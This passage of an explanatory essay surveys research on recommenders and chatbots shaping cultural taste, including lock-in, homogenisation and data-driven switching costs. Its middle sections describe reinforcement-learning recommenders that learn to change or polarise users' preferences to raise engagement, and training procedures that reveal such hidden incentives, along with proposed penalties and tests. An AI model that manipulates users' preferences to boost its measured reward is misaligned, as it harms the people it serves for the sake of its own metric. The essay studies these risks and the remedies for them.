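Hip-hop also shows that a style can survive indifferent gatekeepers. Radio stations did much of what the imagined recommender does, but people could still hear the music at parties and buy the records. In Knight's example, a recommender controls all discovery, which no service does. Listeners today can also find music through friends, concerts, films and other apps. In the illustration, hearing H just once elsewhere would make it the myopic platform's next choice, as long as the platform could detect that the listener had heard it.

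### Why short tests can't settle it

Experiments that last a few weeks can't confirm or refute effects that take years. Netflix's 60-day test was long enough to detect boredom with a particular series, but too short to detect a slowly developing taste for an unfamiliar genre. Dolan reports that one inspiration for the model was that Spotify kept recommending songs Knight loved until he couldn't stand them. Listeners may therefore tire of individual songs quickly enough for a platform to measure, even if they don't tire of genres that quickly.

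Knight's paper proposes comparing algorithmic playlists with ones made by human curators and tracking how people respond to different amounts of exposure, according to Salvador. His model predicts that systems built for short-term engagement will produce narrower recommendations and faster boredom. The comparison would need random assignment, since people who seek out curated playlists may already be more adventurous. Dolan suggests comparing data from before and after services introduced highly targeted recommendations. That would cover a longer period, but people's access to music changed in many other ways at the same time.

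The model also doesn't estimate how many people would cancel, as Salvador notes, so a fall in enjoyment wouldn't show whether the damage would be large enough for a company to notice.

### Whether rivals would play the unfamiliar music

If neglecting H makes listeners worse off, a company could try to attract them by playing it. Companies do care about more than the next click. *ranking by engagement* (2023) argues that platforms value engagement only as a means to an end and would choose retaining users over engagement if they conflicted. It adds that users stay longer with feeds ranked by engagement than with unranked ones. But an unranked feed doesn't deliberately build a taste for unfamiliar things either, so the comparison doesn't show whether engagement ranking retains users better than a feed that does.

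Some exploration brings quick gains. *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?* (Tuzhilin, 2026) describes a recommender that favours items likely to make people curious, to lead them beyond familiar content. In a large randomised experiment on an Asian video-streaming platform, it increased clicks, views and time spent compared with the existing system, and the platform adopted it. Salvador reports that Spotify claims similar success for a new podcast recommender. In tests, people discovered up to 14.3% more new shows, and home-screen plays of podcasts outside their usual habits rose by up to 5.4%. These are Spotify's own figures, but they count against Knight's remark that the company has become noticeably more conservative. Knight gives no numbers for that remark in his summary of the paper.

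Still, these successes involve items people were willing to try straight away. H is unappealing at first, so a recommender that selects for immediate curiosity would probably pass over it too.

Competition may even discourage platforms from looking ahead. Cao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *How Does Competition Affect Exploration vs. Exploitation?*, compare myopic platforms with forward-looking ones, which explore to learn a user's preferences. A forward-looking monopoly recommends more niche content than a myopic one, and earns less at first but more later.

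With two platforms, the user can switch whenever one offers something less appealing, so both explore less than a monopoly would. How far ahead they look depends on the user's patience rather than their own, and if the user cares only about the present, the myopic approach is best. In a model by Aridor and others, users don't stay long and competing firms both end up with myopic algorithms. Cao and colleagues contrast this with their own model, in which the firms usually still look ahead, but less than a monopoly does.

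The extra exploration in a monopoly's forward-looking recommendations can leave users worse off if they are much less patient than the firm, because they put up with too much niche content for a later benefit they care little about. Under competition, Cao and colleagues find that forward-looking recommendations always help users, but firms may gain too little to invest in them. If both firms invest, their total profits can be lower than if neither had, because much of each firm's gain comes from taking the other's users.

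Their model concerns what a platform knows about a user, which the platform can keep to itself. A listener who acquires a taste for H, however, can take it to another platform. One platform might accept a score of 2 to introduce H, and a rival could then play H in the next round and get the 5.

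## Recommenders trained for long-term engagement: the incentive to change the user

Knight recommends that platforms look further ahead, and reinforcement learning is one way to do so. It trains a system to take the actions that earn the most reward over many steps, whereas an ordinary recommender optimizes only for the next choice. But such a system may also learn to move people towards tastes that are easier to satisfy, whether or not this makes them better off.

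### Why looking ahead gives a reason to change people

A system that uses reinforcement learning estimates a long-term value for each recommendation $a$ in each situation $s$:

$$Q(s,a) = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right].$$

Here $r_t$ is the engagement at step $t$, such as a click or the minutes watched, and $\gamma$ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later engagement counts. If $\gamma$ is 0, only the next choice counts.

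Suppose a viewer plays half of the documentaries an app recommends. She has only a 30% chance of playing the first sitcom it recommends, but each sitcom recommendation raises the chance for the next one by 10 points, up to 80%. An ordinary recommender always shows her documentaries, and she plays five out of ten on average. If the app recommended ten sitcoms instead, she would play an average of 6.5. A system trained to maximise plays over ten recommendations would therefore show her sitcoms from the start, losing some plays in the first two rounds but changing her preference to sitcoms.

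The system can learn to change users' tastes even if nobody intends it to. The engineers trained it to increase plays, and even without a concept of taste, it can learn that recommending sitcoms early leads to more plays later. An ordinary recommender can also change tastes, but only as a side effect, because its training doesn't reward it for those later plays.

A far-sighted platform would play style H in Knight's model for the same reason. In both cases, the system gives up some engagement now to build a taste that increases engagement later. The training measures only engagement, which doesn't show whether the system introduced someone to good music or manipulated her.

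A longer horizon can also remove a bad incentive. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but makes people trust later recommendations less. A one-step system will show it, while a system that counts the later losses will avoid it. They say this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Shortening the horizon rules out influence that takes many steps to pay off, but it also keeps the system from accounting for damage that builds slowly.

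### How the training procedure can reveal the incentive

Even a system trained to optimise only its next step can behave as if it planned ahead. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that an algorithm's own behaviour causes in the data it later receives. A recommender judged by how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by making better predictions or by making its users more predictable. Users as a group become more predictable if their interests change or if the unpredictable ones leave.

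Krueger and colleagues call this incentive "hidden" if it exists but training doesn't lead the system to act on it, and "revealed" if training does. They built small tests to find out which training procedures reveal it. In one, a learner chooses in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the current round but raises it by a full point in the next, so always cooperating is better in the long run. However, they set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0, which should make the learner ignore the next round and defect. Cooperation is therefore a sign that the training procedure has revealed the incentive.

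With ordinary training, the learners almost always defected. The result changed with population-based training, in which many learners train side by side and copies of the best-performing fifth regularly replace the worst-performing fifth. A learner that happens to cooperate is rewarded for it in the next round, so it scores well and the procedure copies it. The selection therefore favours learners that act as if they planned ahead, although none of them does. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, sometimes failed even without this selection. In three out of five runs it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time, although $\gamma$ was still 0. It tended to repeat its last action, so cooperation often coincided with the reward for having cooperated the round before.

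The researchers then simulated a news site. Showing people an article increased their interest in its topic, and people who disliked what they saw used the site less. With population-based training, the recommender's accuracy improved sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. Typically, only one type of user was left after a few hundred steps. Population-based training caused extra change only among recommenders more than 60% accurate, so weaker ones apparently couldn't exploit the incentive.

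Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which repeatedly moves each learner to a different copy of the environment, so that another learner benefits from any change it made. This largely worked in the small tests but not on the simulated news site. They had programmed that site's users to be changeable, so the experiment shows that a training procedure can increase such changes, but it doesn't show that real readers change this way.

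Companies improve their recommenders somewhat as population-based training does, by trying versions on separate groups of users and keeping the most successful. If each group keeps the same version throughout a test, a version that makes its users easier to satisfy will get credit for their satisfaction. Switching users between versions every day would be a form of context swapping, but it would also hide slow benefits, such as learning to like H. A test of a few weeks could reward only fairly rapid changes in taste, and Krueger and colleagues didn't study company tests.

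### A recommender that polarises its users first

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) define the problem precisely in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. A system exploits user tampering if, in some situation, its recommendation differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations didn't affect people's preferences. The app that recommends sitcoms meets this definition because it would have kept recommending documentaries if the viewer's taste had been fixed.

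They tested the idea with a Q-learning system that recommends 30 posts to each simulated user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. A "strong left" user, for example, initially clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. Seeing posts from the opposing side makes partisan users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75%.

The system learned a strategy with three phases. During roughly the first quarter of the recommendations, it inferred the user's political leaning. If the user was left-wing, it mainly showed right-wing posts in the second quarter, though the user rarely clicked on them. In the second half it mainly showed left-wing posts to the user, who had by then become more partisan. It did the reverse with right-wing users, but didn't use this strategy on centrists because it couldn't polarise them.

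A much cruder system earned a similar reward. It recommended at random for the first ten rounds and then stuck with the source that had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because it means the Q-learning system tampered with users even though there was little to gain. But about a third of the cruder system's random recommendations to a partisan user would have come from the opposing side, so it polarised people a little too. Its reward is therefore not an accurate measure of what a system could earn without tampering.

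The polarising effect in the simulation comes from research on political posts, and there is no obvious reason why hearing opera should make someone like hip-hop more. The experiment shows that a system can learn to exploit such an effect where one exists, but not whether recommendations affect cultural taste strongly enough to be worth exploiting.

### Forecasting a change of taste

Carroll and three co-authors proposed in 2022 that companies should forecast how a new recommender would change people's tastes before releasing it. Their method, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, starts with records of the lists people saw and what they chose. A neural network reads each user's history and estimates their current preferences, $u$. An assumed rule then turns those preferences into predicted choices from the next list:

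$$P(\text{choose } x) \propto P(x \text{ in list}) \cdot e^{\beta\, x \cdot u},$$

where $x \cdot u$ is how much the user values item $x$ and $\beta$ is how consistently they choose what they value most. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match people's actual choices. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the program has it make a list, simulates a choice from that list, adds the choice to the history and repeats the process.

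The researchers tested this on simulated users, training the network on 7,500 histories of ten steps each. Each user's taste was a direction on a circle, and most users started near 130°. They made users with tastes near 270° choose most consistently, so a recommender could earn more engagement by moving users there. Users also adjusted their tastes partly to suit what they expected the recommender to offer. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning pushed users' tastes strongly into one region of the circle, and a one-step recommender did so less strongly.

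To limit this, the researchers defined "safe shifts", which are changes in taste that they trusted not to be especially harmful. They used two rough versions. One was no change from the user's initial preferences, $u_0$. The other was whatever change would happen if recommendations were random, which leads to preferences $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$. They then trained a penalised system to maximise

$$r_t(u_t) + r_t(u_0) + r_t(u_t^{\text{rnd}}),$$

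where $r_t(u)$ is the value of the chosen item according to preferences $u$. The system therefore loses reward if it leads people to things that they would not otherwise have liked.

The table gives the total value of the items that users chose, judged by each set of preferences.

| Preferences used as the standard | One-step, no penalty | Long-term, no penalty | One-step, penalty | Long-term, penalty |
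|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those the system produced | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Users' initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Those produced by random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-term system scores highest when judged by the preferences it produced and lowest by the other two standards. This is the third link in the argument for entrenchment, that changing what people want raises a system's measured success. But the simulation's designers deliberately made some tastes more rewarding than others, and they acknowledge that real services may not offer the same incentive. The penalised long-term system has by far the best total across the three rows, as expected, since the researchers trained it to maximise that total.

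These figures also depend on exact knowledge of how users' tastes change, which no company has. When the researchers trained the systems on the neural network's forecasts instead, the penalty still worked. By users' initial preferences, the penalised system scored 5.61 and the unpenalised one −1.24. The network was less reliable at measuring harm. It estimated the score of the unpenalised long-term system in the table at 2.05 by the preferences that random recommendations would have produced, when the true figure was −1.09. It still ranked the systems in the right order, so a company might use such a model to compare recommenders but shouldn't rely on it to certify that one is safe.

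### Which preferences should count?

The unpenalised long-term system scores higher than the penalised one (7.49 to 5.28) when each is judged by the preferences it produced, but lower (−0.08 to 6.21) when both are judged by users' initial preferences. More data about users wouldn't settle which comparison matters. Even the 7.49 and the 5.28 are hard to compare, because they are measured against different preferences. The higher score comes largely from simulated users choosing more consistently, which doesn't necessarily mean that they enjoy their choices more.

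In 2024, Carroll and colleagues examined eight possible standards for judging systems that can change people's preferences, and found problems with all of them. One standard, used in ordinary reinforcement learning, scores each moment by the person's preferences at that moment. In one of their examples, a recommender can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He rates the first conspiracy video at −100, but it changes him, and he rates each later one at +100. Under this standard, any system that plans more than two steps ahead will convert him. Judging everything by his final preferences is even more permissive, because his initial objection no longer counts. A streaming service that taught all its users to love whatever was cheapest to license would then count as serving them perfectly.

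Following people's initial preferences would protect Bob, but it would also prevent people from discovering anything they didn't already value. A disco fan of 1978 would never get the repeated exposure that might lead him to love hip-hop. Following someone's initial preferences can also make him miserable. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that followed his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there.

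A third candidate is the taste a person would have developed undisturbed by the system. This allows the disco fan to change, but gives a recommender no credit for introducing him to music he would never have found on his own. It is also unclear what "undisturbed" means. The 2022 study's ideal is a person who can consider everything available, and it uses a random recommender as a substitute. But random recommendations still reflect what the company chose to license, and they change people's tastes too.

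The most attractive standard may be the preferences people would endorse on reflection, knowing the alternatives. By that standard, the disco fan's new taste could be a gain and Bob's new beliefs a loss. But no viewing log records such preferences, so somebody has to decide what they are. People also reflect with tastes and values that their culture has already shaped. And the problem in the poet example could arise here too, if he still endorsed his ambition on reflection but lost it with experience.

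In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster described adaptive preferences, which people form by unconsciously adjusting their wants to what they can get. The fox in the fable can't reach the grapes, so he decides they are sour. Elster distinguished this from deliberately changing one's own character and from learning by experience. If someone stops wanting a thing only because it is unavailable, the want should return when the thing is available again, but someone who has tried both options and prefers one has learned from experience.

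By this test, a viewer who lost interest in documentaries because an app stopped showing them, and regained it when they came back, had an adaptive preference. If she knows both documentaries and sitcoms well and still chooses sitcoms, her taste is harder to dismiss. But the test is hard to apply where liking depends on familiarity, because a genuine taste may take several exposures to return. It is also designed for wants that shrink to fit limited options, so it is less useful when a system creates a new want by repetition. In a 2009 reply, *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences*, Donald Bruckner argued that many adaptive preferences are rational and that the bad ones are those a person wouldn't endorse on reflection. That brings back the problem of identifying what people would endorse.

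A broader reply is that all culture forms taste. Parents, teachers, friends and radio stations shape what people like, and hip-hop's first fans acquired their taste from DJs who were trying to win them over, so nobody has an uninfluenced taste to go back to. This is a good answer to objections to influence itself, and Carroll and colleagues note that influence may be the purpose of an educational or therapeutic system. It is a weaker defence of a system that favours whichever taste produces the most engagement. A music teacher also tries to change what students like, but can explain why a piece is worth hearing, and the students can disagree. Commercial radio is a closer parallel, although it couldn't adjust its programming to each listener's responses.

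Carroll and colleagues suggest one way to avoid choosing a standard: allow only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences a person might come to have. This protects both the original Bob and the converted one, but doing nothing is often the only policy that qualifies. The table suggests that the standards can sometimes agree, since adding the penalty to the one-step system raised its score by all three.

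*Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead proposes capping how much a system can change a person's preferences, both in total and in any single step, compared with a baseline policy. A cap could prevent rapid manipulation without anyone having to identify the ideal taste. But it would treat a change towards hip-hop the same as an equally large change towards conspiracy theories, and somebody would still have to choose the baseline, which the paper says depends on cultural context.

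### How far ahead do real recommenders look?

Companies use reinforcement learning in recommenders, but it doesn't seem to be the norm. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Pinterest engineers, reports that the largest services commonly train on immediate feedback and that reinforcement learning at that scale "remains scarce". It is expensive to introduce, and experiments can give real users worse recommendations.

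Their own system looks ahead only to the end of a session. In a live test on a video platform, it increased the number of videos people watched for more than ten seconds by 15.81%. The engineers trained it on simulated users whose responses came from the company's existing one-step model. Each simulated user's interest profile stayed fixed during the session, and only the record of recent items and reactions changed. The system could therefore learn which sequences keep people watching, but not how to change their long-term tastes.

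*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a Kuaishou system that uses reinforcement learning to build long-term relationships between viewers and the people whose videos they watch. In a late 2024 test on 20% of users of the company's short-video feed, the system raised average watch time by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. The company considers even that retention gain highly significant at its scale.

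Other systems are designed to influence later behaviour, though not necessarily through reinforcement learning. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a Pinterest system that predicts whether people will come back to images they have saved. In a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, clicks on such return visits rose by about 1% to 1.4%. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes another system, which Pinterest tested for three to four weeks. If a company trains a recommender on what people do days later, the training can reward it for anything that brings them back, including a change in what they like.

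None of these tests measured taste outside the service, so the gains could come from better matching, new habits or changed preferences. The experiments with real video viewers found little sign of rapid changes in political attitudes, but they didn't test a system trained to cause such changes. One possible check, based on Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, is for a company to train its system twice in a simulator, once with users whose tastes respond to recommendations and once with users whose tastes are fixed, and see whether the recommendations differ. The reliability of the result would depend on how accurately the simulator models changes in taste.

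### Users who click with the algorithm in mind

Real users, unlike most simulated ones, may know that a recommender is learning from them and try to control what it learns. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* by building a music player and recruiting 750 participants. They told half of the participants to expect personalised recommendations at the end. After a warm-up session, each participant read one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned people's tastes and then listened to more songs.

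People who had read that the algorithm relied mainly on likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as often as people who had read that it relied mainly on listening time. The descriptions didn't affect which songs the player chose, so the music can't explain the difference. Participants who expected personalised recommendations also behaved differently from those who didn't, which suggests they were trying to influence what they would get. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they tried to influence their recommendations on real services. Some ignored songs they liked to avoid hearing too many similar ones, and others used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods.

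This gives people some control over their recommendations, but doesn't show that they can protect their tastes. A listener who skips a favourite song to keep her feed varied is managing what the service offers her, but may not notice a slow change in what she enjoys. Strategic behaviour also makes such a change harder to measure. The 2022 forecasting method assumes that people choose according to how much they value each item, so it would wrongly count her skip as dislike. Cen and colleagues argue that strategic behaviour makes measurement harder for recommenders in general, because people who behave strategically may behave differently under a new algorithm.

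Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, model people who resist by clicking less. A person's taste, $x$, lies between −1 and 1. Each time she accepts a recommendation $u$, her taste becomes

$$x_{\text{new}} = \alpha x_0 + \beta x_{\text{old}} + (1-\alpha-\beta)u,$$

where $x_0$ is her innate taste. Suppose −1 stands for art films and 1 for blockbusters, and that $\alpha$ is 0.3 and $\beta$ is 0.2. If a lover of art films accepts nothing but blockbusters, her taste eventually settles at 0.25, slightly on the blockbuster side. If she then refuses every recommendation, it returns to −0.5 after one round and −0.92 after three. She could also watch some blockbusters and cut back whenever her taste had moved further than she wanted.

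In some cases, this partial resistance leaves her better off than accepting everything, even though she watches less. A companion paper, *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), finds a similar result when her friends also influence her. But both results depend on how the models score changes in taste. In Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's model, any move away from $x_0$ counts as a loss, so learning to love blockbusters cannot count as an improvement in itself.

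The model also assumes that her innate taste returns as soon as she stops watching, and that she can tell how far she has moved from it. The dependent viewer in Rafieian and Zuo's model couldn't use this strategy, because she followed recommendations from the start and never learned her own taste.

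## Chatbots and the lock-in hypothesis

Unlike a recommender, which selects from existing works, a chatbot such as ChatGPT generates new text. Its developers train a language model to predict text from a vast amount of human writing, then adjust it using people's judgements of its answers. If people absorb ideas and phrases from those answers, and developers train the next version on what those people write, that version will learn partly from the previous one.

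In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) predict that this loop will eventually lead a population to converge on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change. They use "lock-in" for a state in which a set of ideas, values or beliefs becomes and stays dominant while the alternatives dwindle. People could all switch to another chatbot and still be locked in, because the ideas become entrenched rather than any product.

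### Counting the same evidence twice

In their mathematical model, one chatbot and $N-1$ people repeatedly take noisy measurements of the same unknown number and try to estimate it. Each person combines their own measurements with the chatbot's latest estimate, and the chatbot combines its measurements with everyone's estimates. The people mistakenly treat the chatbot's estimate as independent evidence, although it already includes their own estimates.

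Let $\lambda_1$ be the chatbot's trust in each person and $\lambda_2$ each person's trust in the chatbot. A trust of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value, and 0.1 means discounting it to a tenth. The group is certain to settle on a false value if

$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1.$$

The left-hand side is the factor by which confidence grows or shrinks on each round trip between the chatbot and the group. With 100 people and both trusts at 0.11, each person takes on 0.11 units for every unit of the chatbot's confidence. The chatbot then takes back 0.11 of that from each person, or 1.21 units from all 100. After ten round trips, the original unit has grown to 6.7, though nobody has learned anything new. Real measurements accumulate only at a steady rate, so the recycled confidence eventually outweighs them and the group stays close to wherever its early measurements happened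 to put it. If both trusts were 0.09, the recycled confidence would shrink by 19% on each trip and the group would find the truth.

A "false" value here is any value other than the exact truth. The theorem doesn't give the size of the error, and a group that gathered plenty of good evidence early on might settle very close to the right answer, but it would still lose the ability to correct itself.

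Even with millions of users, a chatbot may not easily meet the condition, because Qiu and colleagues note that trust in each individual tends to fall as a group grows. If the chatbot gave all its users together only as much weight as one typical user, $\lambda_1$ would be $1/(N-1)$ and the condition would become $\lambda_2 > 1$, which means people would have to trust the chatbot more than themselves.

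The researchers also simulated the loop with 100 agents run on a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. The same model served as an authority that read all the agents' opinions and broadcast a summary. The topics were four arguments from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. On every topic, opinions clustered near one end of the scale. But agents told to trust a single authority might well converge on its view even if it never learned from them, so the convergence alone isn't evidence for the loop. The agents also received no new evidence from outside, which the researchers want to add in future simulations.

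### Falling diversity in real conversations

The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had over a year on a free site running OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models. Qiu and colleagues had a language model list the concepts in each conversation, about 5.4 million in all. An algorithm arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broader groups nearer the root. The main analysis was limited to concepts from users' own messages, and to the 2.5% most concerned with morality, politics or religion.

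They measured how far apart those concepts were in the tree. If $|T|$ is the number of concepts in the whole tree and $|T_{uv}|$ is the number in the smallest branch containing both $u$ and $v$, diversity is

$$D = 1 - \frac{\log E\left[\,|T|/|T_{uv}|\,\right]}{\log |T|},$$

where $E$ is the average over random pairs of concepts. Diversity is 1 if every pair is unrelated and 0 if every concept is identical. In a tree of 10,000 concepts, it is 0.5 if every pair shares a branch of 100.

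This measure is very sensitive to repetition. If 99% of pairs in that tree were unrelated and 1% were identical, the score would also be about 0.5. A modest number of people asking about the same news story could therefore lower it sharply.

The data covered three dates on which the site replaced a model with a newer version. At each one, diversity started to fall or fell faster, and the change was statistically significant. The test, a regression kink design, detects sudden changes in slope, so these "drops" are changes in trend, not overnight losses. Over the year, value-laden concepts became less varied in conversations with GPT-4 but more varied in those with GPT-3.5.

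The paper's main table gives the direction and significance of these changes in slope, but not their size. A separate analysis of heavy users gives sizes, which are small. Each version update was associated with a fall in the main measure of about 12% of the standard deviation left after statistical controls, which narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). The estimates for all six measures of diversity were negative, but only two were significant, each a fall of about 14% of the remaining standard deviation.

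### What else changes with a new version

The kink design assumes that other influences on the conversations change smoothly, so a sudden bend on the day of an update must come from the update. But an update can change several things at once, including who uses the chatbot and what they use it for. If a new version refused more political questions, users would learn to stop asking them, and their messages would become less varied even if their beliefs stayed the same.

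Some outside influences, such as elections and school holidays, also change abruptly. Two of the three updates have the same date, 25 January, in their names. If the site adopted both at around the same time, a single outside event could have affected both results.

Qiu and colleagues removed 97,809 conversations that looked like automated use of the site and repeated the tests with other measures of diversity. The results were broadly similar, though for the last GPT-3.5 update only two of the six measures showed a significant fall and one pointed upwards. They also noted that rival companies' releases didn't coincide with the updates. To address changes in who was using the site, they followed the same heavy users over time, controlling for language, conversation length and how long each person had been using the site. They tested for lasting changes, so a brief rush to try out a new model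 shouldn't explain the result. The analysis can't rule out that these people began using the new version for different tasks.

The researchers call the evidence early-stage and say they don't know why diversity fell. Proving that updates affected users would establish only half the loop. The other half is that earlier users' writing made the new version narrower, and no one can tell from the logs how the models' training data affected their answers. A developer could test this by training two versions, one with recent user conversations and one without, and giving each to a random group of users. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies run randomised trials, and that outsiders could use a browser extension to alter the answers people see.

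The logs also record what people ask a chatbot, which doesn't directly measure their beliefs, just as what they play doesn't directly measure their taste. The average user had only five conversations on the site.

### Do different people get the same suggestions?

The main WildChat analysis leaves out most conversation about films and music. On the measure covering every concept, diversity fell over the year for both models, but updates had no clear effect on heavy users (p = 0.50). The formal model is also hard to apply to culture because it requires a single right answer. It could apply to beliefs about whether a film is well made, but it fits taste less well, since two people who disagree about musicals may both be right about what they like.

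A better reason to expect homogenisation is that developers mostly train a chatbot to suit all its users as a group, as Qiu and colleagues point out, while a recommender tailors its choices to each person. In that respect, a chatbot may be more like Music Lab's single chart than Netflix's homepage.

Di Palma, Biancofiore and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations*, tested this on books, music and films. They gave ChatGPT lists of what real people had liked, asked for 50 recommendations per list and analysed the top ten. The table compares GPT-4 with the most accurate conventional recommender for each type of item.

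| | Gini, GPT-4 | Gini, conventional recommender | Items GPT-4 recommended | Items the conventional recommender recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books (2,234 items) | 0.90 | 0.72 | 1,004 | 1,510 |
| Music (1,507 items) | 0.80 | 0.86 | 944 | 831 |
| Films (1,862 items) | 0.91 | 0.88 | 553 | 744 |

GPT-4 spread its recommendations more widely than the conventional system for music and less widely for books and films. A list of the most popular items had a Gini coefficient above 0.99 in all three cases, so GPT-4 was clearly personalising. The pattern was similar for people with at most ten recorded choices. GPT-4 recommended films about 1.6 times as popular as those chosen by a leading conventional method, but music about a third less popular.

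These are old models, and the film ratings may have been in GPT-4's training data. The test also gave the chatbot a list of each person's favourites, but someone who just types "recommend a good film" provides no such list. Without that information, a chatbot may be more likely to default to famous titles, as Netflix's recommender did when it was short of data. *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) also finds that popularity bias persists when language models recommend items.

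Research on other open-ended requests suggests that switching chatbots may not bring much variety. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 such requests to 25 language models, 50 times each. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

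In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that two answers to the same question will score as similar even when their ideas differ. They found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8 for similarity. Answer pairs in the original study passed that mark two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. In their own test of 15 models, 80.5% of the metaphors about time involved a river, but the rest were varied, and changing the prompt made answers more diverse.

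Neither study compared the models with people. If 80% of people would also have said "river", the chatbots would be repeating a cliché rather than creating one. The missing comparison also matters for film suggestions, since friends and newspaper critics often recommend the same few films too.

### Writing with a chatbot

The evidence is stronger for writing, because experiments have compared people who had a chatbot's help with people who didn't. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) describes an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which story ideas from an AI made individual stories more creative but made different writers' stories more alike. This resembles the diversity paradox. Padmakumar and He similarly found that people who wrote argumentative essays with a model trained on human feedback produced less varied work. According to *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*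 (2026), a study of 2,200 college admissions essays found that each additional human essay added more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay.

AI may homogenize the style of writing more than its substance. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes an analysis of 880,000 texts in which AI made the writing more uniform and less complex but left the core content the same.

The evidence above concerns what people produce while using a chatbot. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found no homogenisation in the essays of students who had been given access to AI. By the second session, the students seem to have been writing without it. That fits the idea that the similarity comes from the chatbot's text and doesn't last once people write for themselves, though one experiment with students can't show the effects of years of use.

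The book market as a whole needn't become less varied when individual books become more alike. Monthly e-book releases on Amazon rose from about 120,000 in late 2022 to about 300,000 by late 2025, according to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*. Even if many of the extra books are AI-assisted and similar to one another, they give readers more to choose from as long as they don't displace the books authors would have written anyway. The same condition applies to AI-generated music.

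### Culture that depends less on people

Qiu and colleagues worry that people's ideas will narrow. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and government without any sudden breakthrough or hostile AI. Until now, culture has needed people to make it, pass it on and enjoy it, which limits how far it can drift from what they want. If AI systems take over more of those roles, songs and stories could spread for reasons that have little to do with human preferences. By contrast, a recommender that changes people's tastes to increase engagement still depends on what people choose.

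*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this and similar scenarios for assuming, often without saying so, that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people steadily lose power. For culture, such a scenario also needs a mechanism that keeps unwanted work in circulation, because a studio that makes films nobody wants to watch will normally run out of money, however cheaply AI makes them.

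Bots that play AI-generated tracks to collect royalties are a small example of culture with no human maker or audience. But the services that pay the royalties get their money from human subscribers and from advertisers trying to reach people. Kulveit and colleagues' argument would be stronger if AI agents began choosing and buying films or songs for people, because producers could then make money from work that met the agents' criteria even if people didn't much like it.

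## Whether people can leave: TikTok's entry and the European right to a feed without profiling

Even someone who knows her own taste well may find it hard to leave a streaming service. Her years of data make the service better for her, and she loses that benefit if she moves to a rival that has no data about her. A company with more users also collects more data, and better predictions from those data attract still more users. These two effects are the usual economic case for lock-in, the last step in the argument for entrenchment.

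In *Data‐enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, Hagiu and Wright (2023) model both learning from the pool of customers, which they call "across-user", and learning from one customer's repeated use, which they call "within-user". Across-user learning helps a company win new customers, because the product works well for them from the first day, while within-user learning only helps it keep the customers it has. In *Is knowledge power?*, a summary for the consultancy Oxera, they argue that a company with both is the hardest to compete with, and recommenders generally have both.

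### What a lost history costs

Suppose a viewer rates the films her current service recommends at 4 stars on average. A rival's recommendations would average 4.2 stars once it had enough data on her. She would rate its first recommendation 3.2, and each later one 0.1 higher until the eleventh reached 4.2. After eight films, her ratings would total 3.6 stars less than if she had stayed, and the total wouldn't be higher until the 28th film. If she gave up before then, she would be locked in by the strict definition, since the better alternative exists and she has even tried it.

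The delay lasts until the rival has collected enough responses, so it varies greatly between media. Someone who watches one film an evening takes four weeks to respond to 28 films. On the Chinese short-video app that ran the sleep-reminder campaign, a typical feed contains about 400 videos a day, so 28 responses are a small part of a day's viewing. Short-video apps are also mostly free, and people can try a new one without giving up the old one.

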